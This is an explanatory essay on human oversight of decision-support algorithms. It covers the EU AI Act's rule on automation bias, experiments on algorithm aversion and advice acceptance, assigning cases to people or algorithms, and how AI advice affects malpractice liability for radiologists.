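The European Union's AI Act has special rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in education, asylum decisions and criminal justice. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text on human oversight as it stood in July 2026. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must supply them in a way that enables the people overseeing them to do five things:

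- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of *automation bias*, which the article defines as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on the system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output;
- interrupt the system or stop it.

The article does not mention a tendency to distrust accurate output. It protects the power to override a system whether or not an override is likely to improve the decision. Its stated aim is to reduce risks that may emerge when a high-risk system is used, which does not obviously include harm from ignoring the system.

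Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names and, as far as they know, the first named in any EU law. The reference appeared in the European Commission's draft of April 2021, but the legislative history gives little explanation for it. The European Parliament had warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgement and so miss opportunities to gain experience, which is the argument about lost skills.

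Still, the article is less one-sided than it seems from naming only one bias. An overseer who understands a system's capacities will know when it outperforms them, and one who interprets a cancer warning correctly will not dismiss it as noise. The article does not prevent a hospital from checking whether its doctors' overrides help patients, or from training doctors to override less.

A rule that guards more against over-reliance than under-reliance may also offset commercial pressure to rely on AI. Companies that sell AI have a reason to persuade customers that it is accurate, and less reason to discuss its mistakes. But this pressure won't prevent all under-reliance, because a company can profit from selling a system even if nobody uses it well.

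The article's rule on remote biometric identification, which means recognising people from a distance, for example by their faces, clearly guards only against over-reliance. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Suppose each checker accepts 90% of correct matches and 20% of wrong ones, independently of the other. Requiring both to agree cuts the share of wrong matches that lead to action from 20% to 4%, and the share of correct ones from 90% to 81%. This trade-off is sensible if a wrong match could send an innocent person to jail, but poor if the system is looking for a lost child and a wrong match leads only to a short conversation.

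A general warning about automation bias involves the same trade-off. In the earlier example of 100 decisions, a warning might lead the person to switch at random in 40% of disagreements instead of 60%. On average, they would then avoid two wrong switches and miss five right ones. The warning would do harm if the two mistakes were equally bad, but a little good if accepting wrong advice were three times as bad as rejecting right advice. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias would be hard to prove in court, because for many decisions nobody can establish what the right answer was. Unwarranted distrust would be hard to prove for the same reason.

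## What gets people to use accurate predictions without trusting wrong ones?

If a hospital forbade its doctors to override an AI warning system, they would have to accept every wrong warning as well as every correct one. A good remedy for under-reliance should raise acceptance of correct advice more than acceptance of wrong advice, and it should improve final decisions.

A remedy can do the second without the first. In the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no decisions, the person and the algorithm disagreed in 35 cases, and the algorithm was right in 25 of those. The next table shows how many decisions the person would get right, on average, after different remedies:

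| | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 60% | 60% | 79 |
| Encouragement to follow the algorithm | 80% | 80% | 82 |
| A general warning about its mistakes | 40% | 40% | 76 |
| Help in telling right advice from wrong | 80% | 40% | 86 |

Encouragement works here only because the algorithm is right in most of the disagreements. If it were right in only ten of the 35, the same encouragement would leave the person with three fewer correct decisions. Only someone who can tell the algorithm's right advice from its wrong advice can score higher than its 85.

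### Letting people adjust the forecast

People may be more willing to use a model if they can correct it when it seems wrong. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) tested this in three experiments where participants chose between their own forecasts and a model's. The tasks were to predict students' percentiles on a maths test and to rank American states by number of airline passengers. Everyone learned the model's average error before choosing.

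| Study | Task | Chose the model when they couldn't change it | Chose the model when they could adjust every forecast slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maths scores | 32% | 76% (by up to 10 percentiles) |
| 2 | Airline passengers | 47% | 75% (by up to 5 ranks) |
| 3 | Maths scores | 47% | 71% (by up to 10 percentiles), 71% (up to 5), 68% (up to 2) |

How much people could adjust the forecasts made little difference, and most adjusted them less than they were allowed to. Those who could move each forecast by up to 2 percentiles moved it by 1.33 on average.

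People who could make small adjustments also had smaller errors in Studies 1 and 3, though the improvement in Study 2 could have been chance. They did better because more of them used the model, not because they improved its forecasts, which they often made worse. Other participants in Study 2 could replace ten of the model's 20 forecasts with any number they liked. They chose the model just as often (77%), but their forecasts were no more accurate than those of people who couldn't change it.

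Letting people adjust a model's predictions very slightly can reduce the average error because more people then choose the model. In a fourth experiment, people who chose to rely on themselves missed by 24.5 percentiles on average, and people who chose the unchanged model missed by 18.2. By a rough calculation, if each person who switches to the model reduces their error by the difference of 6.3, raising the share of people who choose it from 47% to 68% reduces the average error by about 1.3 percentiles. Even if every adjustment of 1.33 percentiles went the wrong way, the adjustments would add only about 0.9 to the average error.

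The fourth experiment also tested whether people would keep using the model after seeing it make mistakes. In the first round, the researchers assigned some people to use the model unchanged and let others adjust it. After people learned how large their errors had been, only those with the unchanged model became significantly less satisfied with their method and less confident in it. In the next round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of the others.

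This remedy improves decisions when the model predicts better than its users and they have no information that it lacks. Participants in these experiments had the same information as the model. But a shop manager who knows about a school's order for 100 hats that the model doesn't account for needs to raise the forecast by 100, and a limit of 10 would block most of that correction. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Fildes and colleagues, in which experts at supply-chain companies reduced errors with their large adjustments but gained nothing from their small, unnecessary ones. A company with staff like these might get better forecasts by allowing a few large changes, each with a stated reason, especially since people tend to give an algorithm the same weight whether or not they have private information.

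### Showing people how the model works

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with a new task and a more transparent model. Their 280 participants used the weather, the time and the type of day to predict how many bikes people would rent in a given hour. About half saw graphs of how each factor raised or lowered the model's predictions.

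| | Chose the model | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Couldn't change the predictions | 51.1% | 128.3 bikes |
| Could adjust them by up to 50 bikes | 73.9% | 109.5 bikes |
| Saw every prediction and could use it freely | No choice to make | 100.0 bikes |
| Saw the graphs | 63.9% | 108.8 bikes |
| Didn't see the graphs | 60.2% | 115.9 bikes |

Letting people adjust the predictions again made them more willing to use the model and reduced their errors. The graphs had no significant effect on either, although the researchers calculate they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect such a small effect reliably. The graphs, shown before the task began, explained the model in general but did not indicate which predictions were likely to be wrong.

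The group with the smallest errors could not choose to work without the model, so an organisation may gain more by showing everyone the predictions than by asking people whether they want them. But this group still did worse than the model, whose average error was about 80 bikes.

Bohlen and colleagues note that 67 of the 68 participants who beat the model had access to its predictions, and suggest that people were finding and correcting its mistakes. Luck could explain much of this. About 165 people could see and change the predictions, and someone who made small random changes to 20 predictions would beat the model nearly half the time.

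### Less aversion or better decisions?

Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 89 results from 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion. The overall effect was 0.23. If this is read like Cohen's *d*, there is about a 56% chance that a person who received a remedy would respond more favourably to the algorithm than a person who did not. Changing the setting in which people used the algorithm had a larger effect of 0.55, which raises that chance to about 65%.

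These figures measure how much aversion fell, not whether decisions improved. Two of the remedies the researchers consider most promising are telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task more objectively. Both could make people more willing to use any algorithm, good or bad, without helping them decide which predictions to reject.

### Telling people when the algorithm is likely to be wrong

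In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) separately measured how often people accepted right and wrong advice. They asked 272 Americans to judge whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, using facts such as age, education and working hours. Four of the five groups had help from an AI that was right about 32 of the 40. One of these four saw only the AI's answers, and the other three also saw information about its accuracy.

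The researchers picked the AI's eight mistakes so that its confidence was suitably low in four and misleadingly high in the other four. The table shows how the extra information changed the odds that people would follow the AI, compared with showing them only its answer. (Odds are the chance of following it divided by the chance of not following it.)

| Extra information | AI right | AI wrong, low confidence | AI wrong, high confidence | Correct decisions |
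|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 79.0% |
| Overall accuracy (80%) | +32% | +38% | +31% | 79.6% |
| Confidence in each answer | +106% | −39% | +179% | 82.5% |
| Overall accuracy, plus accuracy for similar people | +123% | −45% | +88% | 81.5% |

Telling people the AI's overall accuracy hardly improved their decisions. It seems to have made them follow both its right and wrong answers more often, by about the same proportion, although the increases for wrong answers could be due to chance.

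The two kinds of case-by-case information did better. They roughly doubled the odds that people would follow a right answer, without significantly changing the odds that they would follow the eight wrong ones. People given this information also made significantly better decisions than people working without the AI, who were right 78.0% of the time.

But the same information misled people when the AI was wrong and confident. The researchers had arranged for the AI to be confident in half of its mistakes. If a system is confident in most of its mistakes, showing its confidence could make decisions worse. Developers should therefore check on new cases that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. The developers of the British mammogram tool, for example, could run this check on its hidden scores and then display them.

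Behzad and colleagues think that showing users the AI's accuracy for similar people helped them judge the AI slightly better than showing its confidence did. The difference was not statistically significant, and the group that saw the confidence scores made slightly more correct decisions. Participants also learned the right answer after every decision, which doctors and judges often don't. That feedback would have helped participants work out what the figures meant.

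### Systems that sometimes give no advice

Developers can also design an algorithm to abstain, or give no answer, when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose, as before, that ten of the 35 disagreements involve blurred scans. The person is right in eight of those ten, and the algorithm is right in 23 of the other 25. If the algorithm abstains on blurred scans, the person keeps their own answers and gets eight right. If they then switch to the algorithm's answer in a random 60% of the other disagreements, their total rises from 79 correct decisions to 82.6, even though they are no better at judging advice.

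Abstaining may also change how often people accept the advice they still receive. If the person accepted 80% of it, the score would rise to 86.8. If they accepted only 40%, the score would fall to 78.4, slightly worse than if the algorithm had never abstained.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people respond. Their 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, each with two good options and two or three bad ones. For some participants, the AI gave no advice on two of the first six decisions. The researchers then compared how often people switched to the AI's recommendation in the last two decisions, where everyone received advice:

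| | AI had always given advice | AI had sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their own expertise highest (about a quarter) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The self-rated experts responded significantly more favourably to abstention than everyone else did. The drop among everyone else could be chance.

Abstention seems mainly to have kept the experts from losing interest. Among experts whose first answer was a bad option, acceptance of the AI's advice fell from 56.7% to 41.4% over the session when the AI always gave advice, but rose slightly when it sometimes abstained. Experts also found the task less mentally demanding with abstention, but the researchers attribute only about 2 of the 15 percentage points to the lower demand, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

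The AI in this experiment never gave bad advice, so we can't tell from the results whether abstention helps people reject it. The AI also abstained at random, although the experts were told it gave advice when its input would be beneficial. The comparison group was sometimes advised to swap one good option for the other. This may have annoyed the experts, but the researchers found no sign that such disagreements explained the group's lower acceptance of advice. An exploratory analysis suggested that abstention also improved the experts' final answers, as we would expect when all the advice is good and they accept more of it.

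### Giving each case to a person or an algorithm

An organisation can avoid the problem of trust by having either a person or the algorithm decide each case alone. It would:

1. Use past cases to estimate how often the algorithm and unaided staff are right about each kind of case.
2. Send each new case to whichever is likely to do better, allowing for the cost of staff time and of each kind of error.
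3. Have staff decide their cases without seeing the algorithm's predictions.

In the earlier example, giving the blurred scans to the person and the rest to the algorithm produces 91 correct decisions, the most possible with that cue. Abstention alone produces only 82.6, because the person can still reject good advice on the clear scans. The chest X-ray experiment favoured a similar division of work because radiologists combined the AI's predictions with their own judgement so poorly.

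The organisation gives up some oversight in return. Nobody would catch the algorithm's mistakes on the two clear scans that the person would have read correctly. Software faults could also go unnoticed for longer. Child protection staff in Allegheny County could resist faulty risk scores only because they still checked the families' records themselves.

Sorting cases this way also loses information that only staff have, because the organisation can sort cases only by what its records contain. If the program handles the forecasts for hats, the manager who knows about the school's order can't correct them.

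Random checks can restore some oversight. Suppose an algorithm reads 10,000 scans a year alone, and a radiologist independently rereads 200 of them, chosen at random. If the algorithm's error rate jumps from 2% to 10%, the radiologist should find about five errors in the next three months instead of one. Serious but very rare errors would take much longer to find this way.

To make use of what staff know, the organisation could let them claim a case to decide themselves before they see the algorithm's prediction, as long as they write down the relevant information the algorithm lacks. The organisation could then compare the results of claimed cases with the algorithm's predictions, and stop allowing the kinds of claims that don't help.

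### When jurors know that the AI was right

Doctors also have to consider what will happen if a patient sues them. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues studied this in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They presented more than 1,300 members of the public with two invented lawsuits, one about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and one about a radiologist who missed a lung cancer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, give these results for the brain bleed:

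| What the mock jurors learned about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the case involved no AI | 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and a known share of its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| It flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer, again more than when the AI had missed it. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that telling jurors the AI's error rates also made them more lenient toward radiologists who had disagreed with it. Bernstein suggests that jurors who aren't told the error rates tend to assume AI is always right.

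The jurors knew that the AI's warning had been correct, but the radiologist could not have known that at the time. Error rates help jurors see the decision as the radiologist saw it. Dismissing a warning looks much less careless if only one in 26 such warnings turns out to be correct, as with those the British mammogram specialists overruled.

The threat of a lawsuit could make doctors accept more warnings, but it wouldn't help them tell which are right. Suppose a radiologist thinks only about lawsuits, and rejecting a correct AI warning raises the chance of losing one over a missed finding from 56% to 73%. A miss then becomes 1.3 times as bad for the radiologist, and the threshold for accepting a warning falls from the 33% calculated earlier to about 28%. The effect would be larger if a warning on file also made patients more likely to sue.

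Bettelheim reports that Bernstein worries doctors will practise more "defensive medicine", ordering extra scans and tests to protect themselves. If the British specialists had never overruled the tool, they would have called back about 25 more women without cancer for each additional woman who had it or would develop it. Doctors can also follow bad advice without any legal pressure. In experiments by Vinas and colleagues, physicians followed a meaningless label.

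The number of times a radiologist reads a scan also affects how jurors assign blame. In a later experiment with the brain bleed case, 75% of mock jurors found fault with a radiologist who had read the scan once and 53% with one who had read it twice, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. The experiment doesn't show that a second reading catches more bleeds, because the radiologist missed the bleed either way. A second reading also takes time that many radiologists don't have.

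The participants were American mock jurors, and other legal systems assign blame differently. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) extended this research to systems in which court-appointed experts decide whether a doctor is liable.

### Who should pay when medical AI is wrong?

In October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organisation in the United States, proposed dividing responsibility among doctors, AI developers and health systems (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). In November, it called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when AI products injure patients (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*). It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and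 disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

*Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (Xiao, 2026) uses a simple model to show how liability can change whether a doctor relies on an AI's diagnosis. The doctor can quickly confirm the AI's diagnosis, which is 90% accurate, or make an independent one, which is 95% accurate. An error costs 2,000, so the independent diagnosis saves 100 on average, but it takes extra effort worth 60. The doctor will make that effort only if they pay more than 60% of the cost of their errors.

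If the AI were more accurate than the doctor, the doctor would use it however the costs were divided, because it would be easier and safer. In this model, then, liability discourages doctors only from using AI that is less accurate than they are. But the model assumes that doctors know how accurate the AI is and that an error costs them the same whether or not they followed the AI. The mock jurors' verdicts cast doubt on the second assumption.

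Protecting doctors could therefore cause over-reliance, depending on which decisions the law covers. In the earlier example, a worried radiologist had to be 67% sure that an AI's all-clear was right before accepting it. A law that halved what the radiologist stood to lose by wrongly accepting it would lower that threshold to 50%, and the radiologist would send home some patients who needed another look.

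Making developers pay for more of the harm would give them a stronger reason to fix their products' errors, but it wouldn't by itself help doctors decide when to follow the AI. The AMA's demand for performance data is more promising for that purpose. Doctors could use the data to judge how much weight to give a warning, and courts could ask whether a doctor's decision was reasonable given how often similar warnings are right.
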